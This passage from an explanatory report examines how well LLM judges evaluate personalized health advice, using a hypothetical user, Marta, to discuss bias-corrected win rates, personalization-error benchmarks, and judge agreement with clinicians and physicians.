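If the judge picks A in 57% of the labelled pairs but 60% of the unlabelled pairs, the labelled sample was probably a little unfavourable to A, so the formula raises the experts' rate slightly. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's picks track the experts'. If they are unrelated, λ is about 0 and the experts' rate stays the same.

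Suppose there are 300 users with one pair each, experts label 100 of the pairs, and s and t are both 0.75. If every sample matches its expected value, the simple large-sample formulas give these intervals:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's 300 verdicts, uncorrected | 60% | 54% to 66% |
| Correction using s and t | 70% | 48% to 92% |
| Experts' 100 verdicts alone | 70% | 61% to 79% |
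| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | 62% to 78% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the true value of 70%. Correcting with s and t gives an interval too wide to show which arm is better. This judge adds little information beyond the experts' labels, but a better judge would add more. If s and t were both 0.9 and the developer had unlimited judge verdicts, prediction-powered inference would give an interval of about 64% to 76%. Matching that with experts alone would take roughly 250 labels.

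Published comparisons show the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues labelled 10% of their pairs, correction with s and t gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, against 27 to 30 points for the best form of prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes about chatbots, and none was accurate enough for their correction to beat counting the same number of human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. If s and t are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the correction to do better.

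Lee and colleagues' method has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which can be biased if the labelled sample contains an unusually large share of pairs that favour A. Their method still works in that case, provided that s and t stay the same. But GPT-5.2's results with different opponents suggest that s and t often change.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that reusing s and t can produce large errors. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's judgments put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same s and t for both models widened that gap to 33 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting s + t − 1 (Youden's J) and making a weaker claim when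 it is low or differs between models.

It is therefore safest to label a new random sample from the comparison at hand. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to ranking several models when earlier results determine which pair people judge next. If the judge can declare ties, a larger table of error rates must replace s and t. Lee and colleagues describe a version for more than two categories.

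All these methods treat the experts' verdicts as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels contain errors, s and t measure agreement with those labelers, not with the truth. Two coaches may also reasonably disagree about Marta's plans, so at least two coaches should judge each labeled pair.

### What to report

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends stating how many comparisons received a decision and calculating uncertainty at the level of the cluster. Combined with Fiedler's advice on correction, this suggests that a report on a personalization test should state:

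- which two arms competed, which judge model and prompt decided, and what the judge knew about each user;
- the numbers of wins, losses, ties, order reversals and unreadable answers, and how ties and reversals counted;
- the numbers of users, questions per user and runs per question, and whether the runs were averaged or put to a majority vote;
- the win rate with a 95% interval that treats each user as a cluster;
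- how many pairs experts labelled, how those pairs were chosen, the full table of judge and expert verdicts, and the corrected win rate with its interval;
- how often each arm's advice failed the safety gate;
- every judge, prompt and comparison tried, including those that favoured the other arm.

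## Can a judge tell well-fitted advice from advice that merely mentions personal details?

Even a carefully reported win rate is of little use if the judge prefers plans that sound personal to plans that fit. A third plan for Marta tests for this preference because it correctly mentions her knee and short sleep but keeps the generic plan's exercises. A rubric can include an instruction to give no credit for mentioning details without adapting the plan to them, but judges don't always follow it.

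### Sounding personal

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports a comparison much like Marta's, though not about health. Five models each answered general requests twice, once without any information about the user and once with facts that at least two of three annotators considered relevant. The annotators and the same five models then saw both answers in random order and rated which they preferred. People found the personalized answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. All five models rated the personalized answers more highly than people did.

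Several open-weight models rewarded the mention itself, giving higher ratings to answers that openly cited a fact about the user. For human raters, citing a fact made a difference of only 0.03 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 was close to them, rating such answers 0.07 points lower, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether mentioning a personal detail raises or lowers an answer's rating. Models that cited facts more often in their own answers also rewarded this more as judges, although a correlation across five models is weak evidence.

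Giving the judge the user's record helps a great deal. In *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 prompts under different instructions. One instruction was to write as if it knew the user well, though it had no information about any user. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers from 1 to 10, and for one of the scores it also read a randomly drawn user profile.

| Instruction to the writer | Personalization, judge without a profile | Personalization, judge with a random profile | Overall quality |
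|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 4.87 | 8.06 |
| Write as if you know the user | 8.89 | 5.48 | 6.46 |
| Write warmly | 3.92 | 5.56 | 7.62 |

Without a profile, the judge was almost completely fooled by the pretence of personalization, even though it rated those answers worse overall. Adding the profile removed most of the problem, and the pretence then gained only 0.61 points. A warm tone gained slightly more, so a friendly plan could still get some credit for fitting Marta.

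### Nine ways to misuse a record

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) presents a more demanding test with 403 invented scenarios. Each is a conversation of about 27 turns that covers several tasks and ends with a request. The researchers first specified whether each fact about the user should be ignored, should inform the response, or had to be satisfied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the conversation and two responses to the request, one correct and one with a single planted error. When the error was to leave out a fact, the researchers showed the model only the final request so that the omission would be convincing.

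The judge reads the conversation and one response, then decides whether the response uses the history correctly, too little or too much. The table adapts the nine error types to Marta's case and gives the share of each that two of the judges recognized. The first three types are under-personalization and the next three are over-personalization. In the last three, the response gives one fact too little influence and another too much, so a verdict of either "too little" or "too much" counts as recognizing the error.

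| Planted error | What it might look like for Marta | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete omission | Running from the first Monday, with no trace of the knee | 63.6% | 65.9% |
| Partial omission | Protects the knee but ignores the short nights | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Explicit violation | Calls this the perfect time to start hill sprints | 44.7% | 57.4% |
| Irrelevant use | Justifies cycling by her love of detective novels | 78.1% | 62.5% |
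| Scope leakage | Limits her to hotel-room exercises she once wanted for a business trip | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Unsupported inference | Assumes from her desk job that she hates gyms | 90.7% | 86.0% |
| Outdated information | Still rules out running after the knee has healed | 61.3% | 77.4% |
| Over-dominance | Puts her mild liking for early workouts ahead of her need for sleep | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| Underweighting | Mentions the knee, then has her run anyway | 93.2% | 93.2% |
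| *False alarms on correct responses* | | 24.6% | 10.9% |

Both judges caught nearly all cases of underweighting, the fault in Marta's third plan, but these errors are easy to see. The five judges recognized 71% of them on average when they read only the final request and the response, because the contradiction is visible in the response itself, as when a plan cites a sore knee and prescribes running. Over-dominance is much harder to spot because every fact is true and relevant, and the error is only in how much weight each one gets.

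Outdated information matters for any app that keeps a long record. Suppose Marta once told her app, "No running at all, my knee can't take it." Three months later she mentions in passing that her physiotherapist has cleared her to run. A plan that still keeps her on the bicycle is based on something she did say, but it no longer fits her, and the generic plan may now be better. The benchmark includes a similar case, in which a student insists on an online-only course and later casually accepts a hybrid one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge misses the error if it goes by how forcefully the student spoke instead of which statement came last. Dating every entry in the record might help.

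### How people did on the same cases

Two graduate students judged the responses from 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions as the models.

| Errors recognized | Under-personalization | Over-personalization | Mixed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
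| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

Each person recognized 34 of the 36 under-personalized responses, but Kimi K2.5 recognized only 23. This gap matters most for a test like Marta's, where the flaw in the generic plan is that it doesn't use her record.

Kimi beat both people on over-personalization, but it also wrongly flagged 26 of the 100 correct responses. GLM-5 is better evidence that models can match people here, since it recognized 60% with only 9 false alarms. The people's low score may mean that they didn't count a stray personal remark as an error, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that mentioning personal details made little difference to human ratings. The two people also differed from each other, scoring 62.5% and 50.0%. Their score for mixed errors is probably a little high, because they judged those cases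 in a separate batch and could guess which kind of error to expect.

Human annotators mostly agreed with the benchmark's answers. Two other annotators confirmed the planted error in 88 of the 100 scenarios, and the researchers rewrote the other 12 responses before testing anyone. The people who had served as judges also decided how much influence each fact deserved. They agreed with each other 70% of the time and, after settling their differences, matched the benchmark 86.3% of the time. Some of what counts as good personalization is therefore open to dispute.

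The public version of the paper leaves out the individual results of the fifth judge, Claude Opus 4.6, citing release restrictions, so the "best" judge is the best of four. On a separate sample of 50 scenarios, all five judges together recognized 64.4% of errors, while the four with published results averaged 56% on the full set. Claude Opus 4.6 may have done much better than the others, although the different samples could explain part of the gap. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026.

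### The right passage, the wrong conclusion

The judges often noticed a problem but mistook too little personalization for too much. In 26.6% of their verdicts on under-personalized responses, they said the response used the history too much. A judge making this mistake might read the plan that has Marta running on her bad knee and complain that it relied too heavily on her wish to get fit. A developer who believed this would make the system use less of her record, when it needs to use more.

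Some of these responses contained a second, unplanned error that really was over-personalization. Excluding those responses lowered the rate only to about 20%. Liu and colleagues also read the reasons for all 173 reversed verdicts. In every case, the judge cited a real passage from the conversation but misjudged whether it applied or how much it should count.

Highlighting the relevant passages raised the four judges' recognition rates by only 1.5 to 4.0 points, because finding the passages had not been the main difficulty. Asking judges to list the evidence first made them recognize more errors but also raise more false alarms. Having them fill in a table of facts mostly reduced both.

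Judges were better at deciding whether a fact applied at all than at deciding how much weight it should have. Kimi recognized 72.9% of errors about whether a fact applied and 58.8% of errors about its weight. A judge may therefore do better with a record that reads "no running until stairs are painless" than with one that reads "knee still aches", because the first specifies how much the knee problem should limit the advice.

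Removing evidence hurt the judge's performance far more than highlighting evidence helped. Deleting the passages that a correct response relied on raised false alarms from 12.4% to 67.6%, while deleting the same number of unrelated passages raised them only to 14.4%. If a developer shortens Marta's record to save money and loses her sleep data, the judge may treat the fitted plan's bedtime advice as made up.

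### Judging the two responses side by side

Liu and colleagues then had all five judges compare the correct and faulty responses in both orders and say which used the history more appropriately. The judges were right 89.0% of the time and made the same choice in both orders on 90.5% of pairs. This means they chose the correct response in both orders on about 84% of pairs and the faulty one in both orders on about 6%.

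When the judges instead scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the correct one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in about 1%. If a tie counts as half right, scoring reaches 81%, and the advantage of direct comparison shrinks from about 26 points to about 8.

The pairwise format suits this task for two reasons. An omission is hard to notice in a single plan, but it becomes obvious when the plan beside it has a paragraph on Marta's knee. The judge can also pick the better plan even if it misidentifies whether the other one uses her record too little or too much.

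The same design probably makes the pairwise format look better than it is. One response in each pair is correct and the other has one planted error, so comparing them makes the error easy to spot. Two real plans for Marta would each have several strengths and faults. If one protected her knee but ignored her sleep, and the other did the reverse, the judge would have to weigh these trade-offs, the task these judges did worst.

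The faulty responses could contain other clues, since the model often wrote them with less information. To check whether it mattered which model wrote the responses, Liu and colleagues had Mistral Large 3 rewrite them all. For judges outside the Claude family, accuracy on matched pairs, with each response judged separately, fell by only 0.5 points. The scenarios mostly concern everyday tasks such as choosing a course or a restaurant. A few include health facts, such as a child's peanut allergy, but none involves a 12-week exercise plan. For judges of this strength, 89% is therefore nearer to a best case than to what a developer should expect on health advice.

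### Can a judge stand in for the user?

In all these tests, someone other than the user decided which advice fitted. Marta might hate swimming pools, but her record wouldn't show this and an outside reader wouldn't know it, so a judge choosing on her behalf would have to guess.

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested whether an LLM could use a description of a real person to tell which of two answers that person had preferred. GPT-4 was right on 72.8% of pairs from chatbot conversations, 63.5% of survey questions and 59.1% of reactions to distressing news stories. It reached 94.6% on a fourth collection, made from Reddit posts, but there one answer openly reflected the description, so GPT-4 could choose correctly with little judgement, for example by matching a stated love of the outdoors to a sentence about hiking.

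People given the same descriptions did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three crowd workers was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. The descriptions didn't contain enough information, so Dong and colleagues had the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100. GPT-4 was right 80.4% of the time on survey questions where it rated its certainty at 80 or higher, but only 480 of the 3,015 questions met that threshold.

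Later studies gave judges richer information about the person. *PersonaJudge* (2026) compares giving the judge examples of a person's own past verdicts with giving it other people's. With one example, whose verdict it was made almost no difference, but the advantage of using the person's own verdicts grew with more examples. It appeared for 20 of 21 people when they rated helpfulness and 15 of 21 when they rated harmlessness. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4.1 read summaries of 47 listeners' histories and identified 66% of the recommended episodes that clashed strongly with a listener's tastes.

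*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. It tests a system that proposes ways to tailor a literature review to a researcher, then writes the review. Judges comparing proposals for invented users chose the personalized ones over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, but in an early trial, five real users liked both kinds about equally often. The team then interviewed 21 researchers, who were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. Four LLM judges had the same material and six worked examples, but none predicted the researchers' satisfaction better than always giving the most common answer. The researchers' most frequent complaint about the proposals was that they were too narrow, and a judge looking for personal details could easily count that narrowness as a strength.

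Other studies report very high agreement, but with outside readers. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students gave 419 individual verdicts, and the judge matched their majority choice in 90.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports 97.5% agreement on 2,830 pairs, but its judge had a rubric of what each person wanted. The pairs were also easy, since people had scored the better answers 0.97 on average and the worse ones 0.12.

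In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 rated the severity of errors such as bringing a user's love of lively parties into a question about a moody cat. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two people (weighted kappa 0.87), but it had been given the intended answer. A judge can reliably check whether advice fits a person's needs once someone has worked out what those needs are, but working them out is harder.

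The travel-planning result in *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) falls between these. The researchers invented 20 people, and participants playing them produced realistic browsing histories. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote travel plans from different amounts of this data and scored them. The researchers compared its scores with the average of those given by eight people.

Correlations of about 0.5 are better than they sound because the eight people also disagreed with one another. When they scored how well plans matched a traveller's preferences, one person's scores had a reliability of 0.47, and the eight-person average had a reliability of 0.88. A ninth person's scores should then correlate with the average at roughly √(0.47 × 0.88), or 0.64. The last column gives this estimate for all three criteria.

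| Criterion | Gemini and the eight-person average | A ninth person and that average, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Match with preferences | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Pleasant surprise | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Sound reasons | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The judge was somewhat worse than one extra person would have been. That may be good enough for comparing systems over many users, which is how Maeda and colleagues used it. The judge's average score rose from 2.28 for plans written without personal data to 4.32 for those written from the full history. Part of that rise may have occurred because the judge read the same full history as the planner in the top-scoring condition. The eight people also rated plans for invented travellers, so even perfect agreement would not have shown what a real traveller wanted.

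### Giving the judge someone else's record

A result from Dong and colleagues suggests testing a judge by removing personal details. When they cut the descriptions of the people in the chatbot conversations down to religion alone, GPT-4 was still highly certain on 92 pairs and judged 81 of them correctly. It could hardly have done this from religion. They attribute the result to one answer often being plainly better, whoever was asking.

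A developer can look for the same effect by replacing Marta's record with another user's and having the judge compare the same two plans for the same request. If the judge still prefers the fitted plan for a 30-year-old with healthy knees who sleeps eight hours, its preference did not depend on how well the plan fits Marta. The plan may be written more clearly, or it may be better for almost anyone.

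Here is how the results might look for 100 users, with no ties:

| | Stranger's record: picks fitted | Stranger's record: picks generic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own record: picks fitted | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Own record: picks generic | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The usual report would give a win rate of 72%, but 48 of those 72 wins would have gone the same way with a stranger's records. Matching plans to people adds 72 − 55, or 17 points, to the fitted arm's win rate. Some verdicts would change on any second run, so the developer should also repeat the comparison with the users' own records to count those changes.

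The logic resembles a proof by Spohn and colleagues. In their benchmark, a user may like or dislike a trait such as a persuasive style, and chance decides which. If p_j is the user's liking for trait j and J_j is the judge's score for how strongly the answer shows it, the answer earns

r = Σ p_j J_j

Because p_j averages zero and an answer written without knowledge of the user can't depend on it, such an answer has an expected reward of zero however biased the judge is. The exchanged record works in a similar way. If all users send the same request, neither arm had access to the records, and the strangers come from the same group of users, the two win rates should be equal on average. A judge's preference for warm or tidy plans raises both win rates.

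The stranger's record should differ from the user's in the details that affect the advice, but not in everything. Another user with a sore knee might need the same plan, so an unchanged verdict would be correct, while a record that differs in every way makes the test too easy. For Marta, a good choice would be a woman of about her age with a desk job, healthy knees and normal sleep. *Less Is Personal* (2026) swapped the profiles given to a writing model, with several kinds of replacement ranging from a similar record belonging to another user to a whole different profile.

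A changed verdict is harder to interpret than an unchanged one. When the judge is given the stranger's record, the plan refers to a knee injury the stranger doesn't have, and the judge may reject it for that reason alone. Marta's third plan, which mentions the knee and then has her run anyway, would lose for the same reason, so this test alone can't show whether the judge is responding to well-fitted advice or to the mention of her knee. The developer can repeat the test after deleting the sentences that refer to the user and keeping the exercises, amounts and timing. The third plan then becomes the generic one again, while the fitted plan still starts with cycling and delays the running. If the judge now prefers the fitted plan with Marta's record but not with the stranger's, it is responding to the advice.

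## Does an LLM judge pick the same winner as health experts?

A judge that responds sensibly to Marta's record may still choose a different plan from a dietitian or physician who reads the same pair. Two studies, a small one from 2024 and a German hospital audit from November 2026, compared LLM judges directly with experts. In both, the judges agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with one another. Neither study involved a personal plan like Marta's, so the gap may be larger or smaller for health advice.

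### Dietitians and psychologists in 2024

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group read 25 requests from its own field, on topics such as food allergies or anxiety, and compared two answers to each request, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo. The experts picked the better answer overall, then answered two narrower questions, such as which answer was more personalized. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with a general prompt and once with an instruction to act as a dietitian or psychologist.

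| Agreement | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Overall: GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Overall: GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Personalization: GPT-4 and experts | 56% | 67% |
| Personalization: GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 44% | 67% |

Guessing would match the experts' pick about half the time. The abstract gives only the 68% and 64%, which are for a judge with the expert prompt, not an ordinary judge.

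The expert prompt seems to help, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4's overall figures are all multiples of 4%, which would be the case if each of the 25 requests counted once. If so, the prompt added one match in each field. The 95% interval for 17 matches out of 25 is about 48% to 83%, which includes both the rate expected from guessing and the rate at which the dietitians agreed with one another.

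The personalization figures are even less certain. Each of 25 requests had two narrower questions, spread over five categories, so each category had only about ten. The drop from 56% to 44% in dietetics could be a difference of one verdict, from five matches out of nine to four. The two fields also defined personalization differently. The dietitians' questions were about how well an answer was tailored to the individual, but some of the psychologists' were about encouraging language and understanding the patient's feelings, so part of the 67% measures agreement about warmth.

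### The reasons each side gave

The experts often rejected answers because they were wrong or risky. One dietitian objected that an answer about diabetes did not warn of the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems, and the reasons it gave mostly repeated details from the request or the answers.

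The experts and GPT-4 also disagreed about clarity. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short, well-ordered advice that a client could absorb. On personalization, the experts looked for culturally familiar foods, attention to allergies and recognition of the client's emotional state. GPT-4 noted that an answer suited the kind of person mentioned, but gave less explanation. Both favored a positive tone and advice to see a professional.

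GPT-4 wrote its reasons after choosing, so they are weak evidence of how it chose. The prompt may also have contributed to the disagreement. Even the version that gave GPT-4 an expert role told it to pick the best output "from a human perspective", which isn't the same as asking what a dietitian would choose.

Ten lay people judged the pairs in each field, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time. The expert prompt lowered this to 76%. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. Such a judge might be useful for predicting which plan Marta would like, but less useful for finding the one that protects her knee.

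GPT-4 is an old model, and newer LLM judges can agree more closely with people who have no clinical training. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, two employees of the developer compared answers to 120 questions about invented health records. They agreed with each other on 92% of pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with each of them on 90%, and GPT-6 Sol on 78% to 80%. Most of the LLM judges' choices came from scoring each answer separately rather than comparing the two directly.

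The topic is close to Marta's, but neither employee had clinical training. People and judges may also both have preferred longer answers. The preferred system's answers were about a third longer, and on the 22 pairs of similar length, the two employees chose it only 59% and 50% of the time.

*IndoNutriQA* (2026) suggests that one of the dietitians' complaints still holds. When scoring single answers, its LLM judges came close to nutrition experts on factuality and completeness but were too lenient on safety.

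### Six judges in a German hospital

Pakull and colleagues published their audit in *npj Digital Medicine* on November 4, 2026. They compared six LLM judges with clinicians at a German university hospital, using four collections of German clinical text. The judges were gpt-oss-120b, two versions of Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next-80B, Magistral Small and MedGemma 27B, which has extra medical training. All six have downloadable weights, so a hospital can run them without sending patient data to an outside company.

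In these collections, clinicians had scored summaries of medical reports and of nursing notes, marked errors in letters that explain cancer test results to patients, and compared pairs of discharge summaries. The table shows agreement measured by Gwet's AC, averaged over the criteria for each task, with the range across judges and prompts.

| Text | Format | Experts with one another | Judges with experts |
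|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing summaries | Scores | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Report summaries | Scores | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Patient letters | Pass or fail | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| Discharge summaries | Pairwise | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the version of AC used for scores gives partial credit for near misses. But the judges also fell furthest short of the experts' agreement with each other on the pairwise task, where even the best result was 0.28 lower.

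That task had 35 pairs, each with one human-written summary and one by Qwen3-235B. Four clinicians compared them on completeness, clinical utility, efficiency, organization and which seemed human-written. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.93 on which summary seemed human-written, but only about 0.50 on completeness and clinical utility. The LLM judges' agreement with the clinicians ranged from −0.06 to 0.39 on completeness and from 0.09 to 0.42 on clinical utility. Completeness and clinical utility are closer to what a developer would want to know about Marta's plans, but experts also find them hard to judge.

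When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of the summaries, the judges reversed 17% to 34% of their verdicts. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B reversed the fewest, and MedGemma reversed the most despite its medical training. Reasoning did not significantly change the accuracy of Qwen3-235B's pairwise verdicts.

The researchers also tried to improve the judges by changing the prompt. Adding the detailed rules that the hospital had used to train its human raters increased every model's scoring error, and changes in pairwise accuracy ranged from a gain of 10 points for Magistral to a loss of 7 for the standard version of Qwen3-235B. Adding sample judgements raised pairwise accuracy for all six models, including by 14 points for gpt-oss-120b. Pakull and colleagues suggest that a written rule overrides a model's existing meaning for a word such as "thorough", while an example refines it.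 A majority vote of three judges brought no clear benefit.

This suggests that, in a test of personalization, the judge should be given a few pairs that a coach has already decided instead of a longer definition of fit. The examples should come from users outside the test. No prompt improved results in all three formats for any model, so the developer would still have to check the effect on expert-labelled pairs.

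### What happens when a judge replaces the panel

Pakull and colleagues replaced the clinicians' verdicts with those of gpt-oss-120b, using the prompt with examples. The winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons, with a wide 95% interval of 26.9% to 58.4% because there were only 35 pairs. The researchers chose this judge for its agreement with the same clinicians, so a judge picked in advance might do worse.

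The published percentages correspond to 175 decisions, one for each of the five criteria in each pair:

| | Clinicians | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written summary better | 148 | 116 |
| Model-written summary better | 13 | 59 |
| Tie | 14 | 0 |

The 41.7% is 73 of these decisions. Fourteen of them changed because the clinicians had a tie and the judge never declared one. In the other 59, the judge chose the summary that the clinicians had rejected. That is 37% of the 161 decisions in which the clinicians had a preference, which is a little lower than the headline figure but still a lot. A program that always picked the human-written summary would have matched the clinicians on 85% of all decisions, compared with 58% for the judge.

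The winner changed least often (23%) when the question was which summary seemed human-written. It changed most often (54%) on clinical utility, the criterion that matters most for patients, where this judge did no better than chance.

Replacing experts with an LLM judge also caused problems in the other formats. gpt-oss-120b gave a different score from the clinicians in 57.2% of cases, and tended to overrate accuracy and conciseness and underrate thoroughness. In error detection, the best judge missed 10% of the serious errors in the patient letters but raised many false alarms, while MedGemma with the detailed rules missed 87%.

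The LLM's scores differed most from the experts' on texts where the experts were unanimous, partly because any other score on those texts counts as a clear departure. In the pairwise task, accuracy was lowest on pairs that the clinicians disagreed on and rose sharply when more of them agreed.

### Do judges prefer text written by models?

Pakull and colleagues conclude that all six judges favoured model-written summaries, based partly on verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries. MedGemma's reversals went towards the model's summary on 32% of items and towards the human one on 2%. But a judge that reverses itself picks each summary once, so the reversal can show which position it prefers but not which kind of text. MedGemma matched the clinicians 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second, as expected from a judge that favours the first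 text.

The average across the two orders is more informative, and it was 42% for MedGemma and about 43% for Magistral. The clinicians nearly always preferred the human-written summary, so picking at random would match them about 46% of the time, allowing for ties. The models' slightly lower scores suggest some preference for model-written text, though not a strong one given the small sample.

For gpt-oss-120b, the substitution test suggests no such preference. Random mistakes alone would make the judge's picks more evenly split than the clinicians' lopsided ones. If the judge had made random mistakes at its actual rate of 37% and split the ties evenly, it would have picked the human-written summary about 106 times, but it did so 116 times.

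A developer who compares a model's advice with a human coach's should worry about both the judge's possible preference for model-written text and random error, since either can make a much better coach look only slightly better.

There is stronger evidence that recent judges favour their own medical answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians, then rank all eight anonymous answers to each. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed the same answer. The difference was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Removing the scoring criteria had little effect, and revealing the models' names reduced the average bias by only 0.09 positions.

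All eight models favoured themselves here, whereas nearly half of the 20 models in Yang and colleagues' test favoured other models. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on the task and the measure as well as the model. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their study shows where judges disagree but not which judges experts would agree with.

### How much of the audit applies to health advice?

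The German audit is good evidence that a judge can score single texts well and still choose badly between two, but it is weaker evidence about the error rate in a test like Marta's. A discharge summary condenses what has already happened to a patient, and a reader can check it against the hospital's notes. A fitness plan recommends what someone should do next, and several plans may be equally good, so experts may agree less about advice.

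The clinicians also strongly preferred one kind of summary, so most decisions should have been easy for a judge that shared their standards. Choosing between two personalized plans by the same model would often be harder, though the judge wouldn't have to compare a human's style with a model's.

The language and the choice of judges probably made the results look worse than a developer should expect from the strongest models in English. The audit excluded closed models such as Claude and GPT, and the researchers compressed the largest models they did include to fit their computers. But when *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared single-answer scores on five clinical tasks, the closed models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 all failed to match physicians' agreement on at least one.

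### Newer judges and 149 physicians

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger pairwise test that included closed models. In it, 149 US physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool. The 620 main questions came from practising physicians, and each rater judged questions in their own specialty. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs, also without the systems' names, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, ease of verification and completeness.

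The physicians put OpenEvidence first on all five criteria, and the judges generally agreed. They disagreed much more about the order of the other three systems. Feng and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Four systems form six pairs, so tau can be converted into the number of pairs that a judge put in the same order as the physicians. A random ordering would match the physicians on three pairs on average.

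| Judge | Average tau | Pairs of systems in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 of 6 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 2.8 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 of 6 |

GPT-5.5 was the worst of the three judges, largely because it rated its own answers highly, while the physicians ranked them last on every criterion. Combining the three judges produced a worse ranking than using Gemini or Claude alone. All three judges also reported wider gaps between the systems than the physicians did.

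Tau makes some small disagreements look serious because reversing two nearly equal systems lowers it as much as reversing two that are far apart in quality. For example, the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, with wins minus losses at −1.5% and −2.1% of comparisons. The results also don't show how often a judge picked the same answer as a physician on a given question. Agreement would probably be modest, because the physicians agreed only weakly with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on ease of verification.

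The sample is also limited because only about 1% of the physicians contacted completed the survey. OpenEvidence recruited and paid them, though the researchers have no affiliation with the company. The judges used minimal reasoning, so they may do better with more. The result supports developers using a strong judge to find a clear winner, but not to rank several similar health coaches.

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh et al., 2026) tested whether telling a medical model to act as an emergency physician or nurse improved its answers. The judges were GPT-5 and two medical models. For each of two tasks, the researchers selected 50 pairs of answers on which all three judges had agreed. The judges had preferred the answer with the medical role in 25 pairs and the one without it in the other 25. Three clinicians, who all co-wrote the paper, then compared the answers without knowing which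 was which.

On questions about patient safety, the clinicians chose the medical role in 77.5% of the verdicts in which they were at least 50% confident. Abdullahi and colleagues treat this as support for the LLM judges, but the judges chose that role in only half the pairs. If the confident verdicts were split evenly between those pairs and the rest, the clinicians agreed with the judges at most 72.5% of the time, even though the judges were unanimous on every pair. On the quality of the reasoning in triage decisions, the clinicians had low confidence in 95.9% of their verdicts, so those verdicts aren't a firm standard for evaluating the judges.

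In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o, an older judge, ranked several answers at once, including its own. Its ratings also differed significantly from those of four medical professionals.

### Experts can prefer unsafe advice

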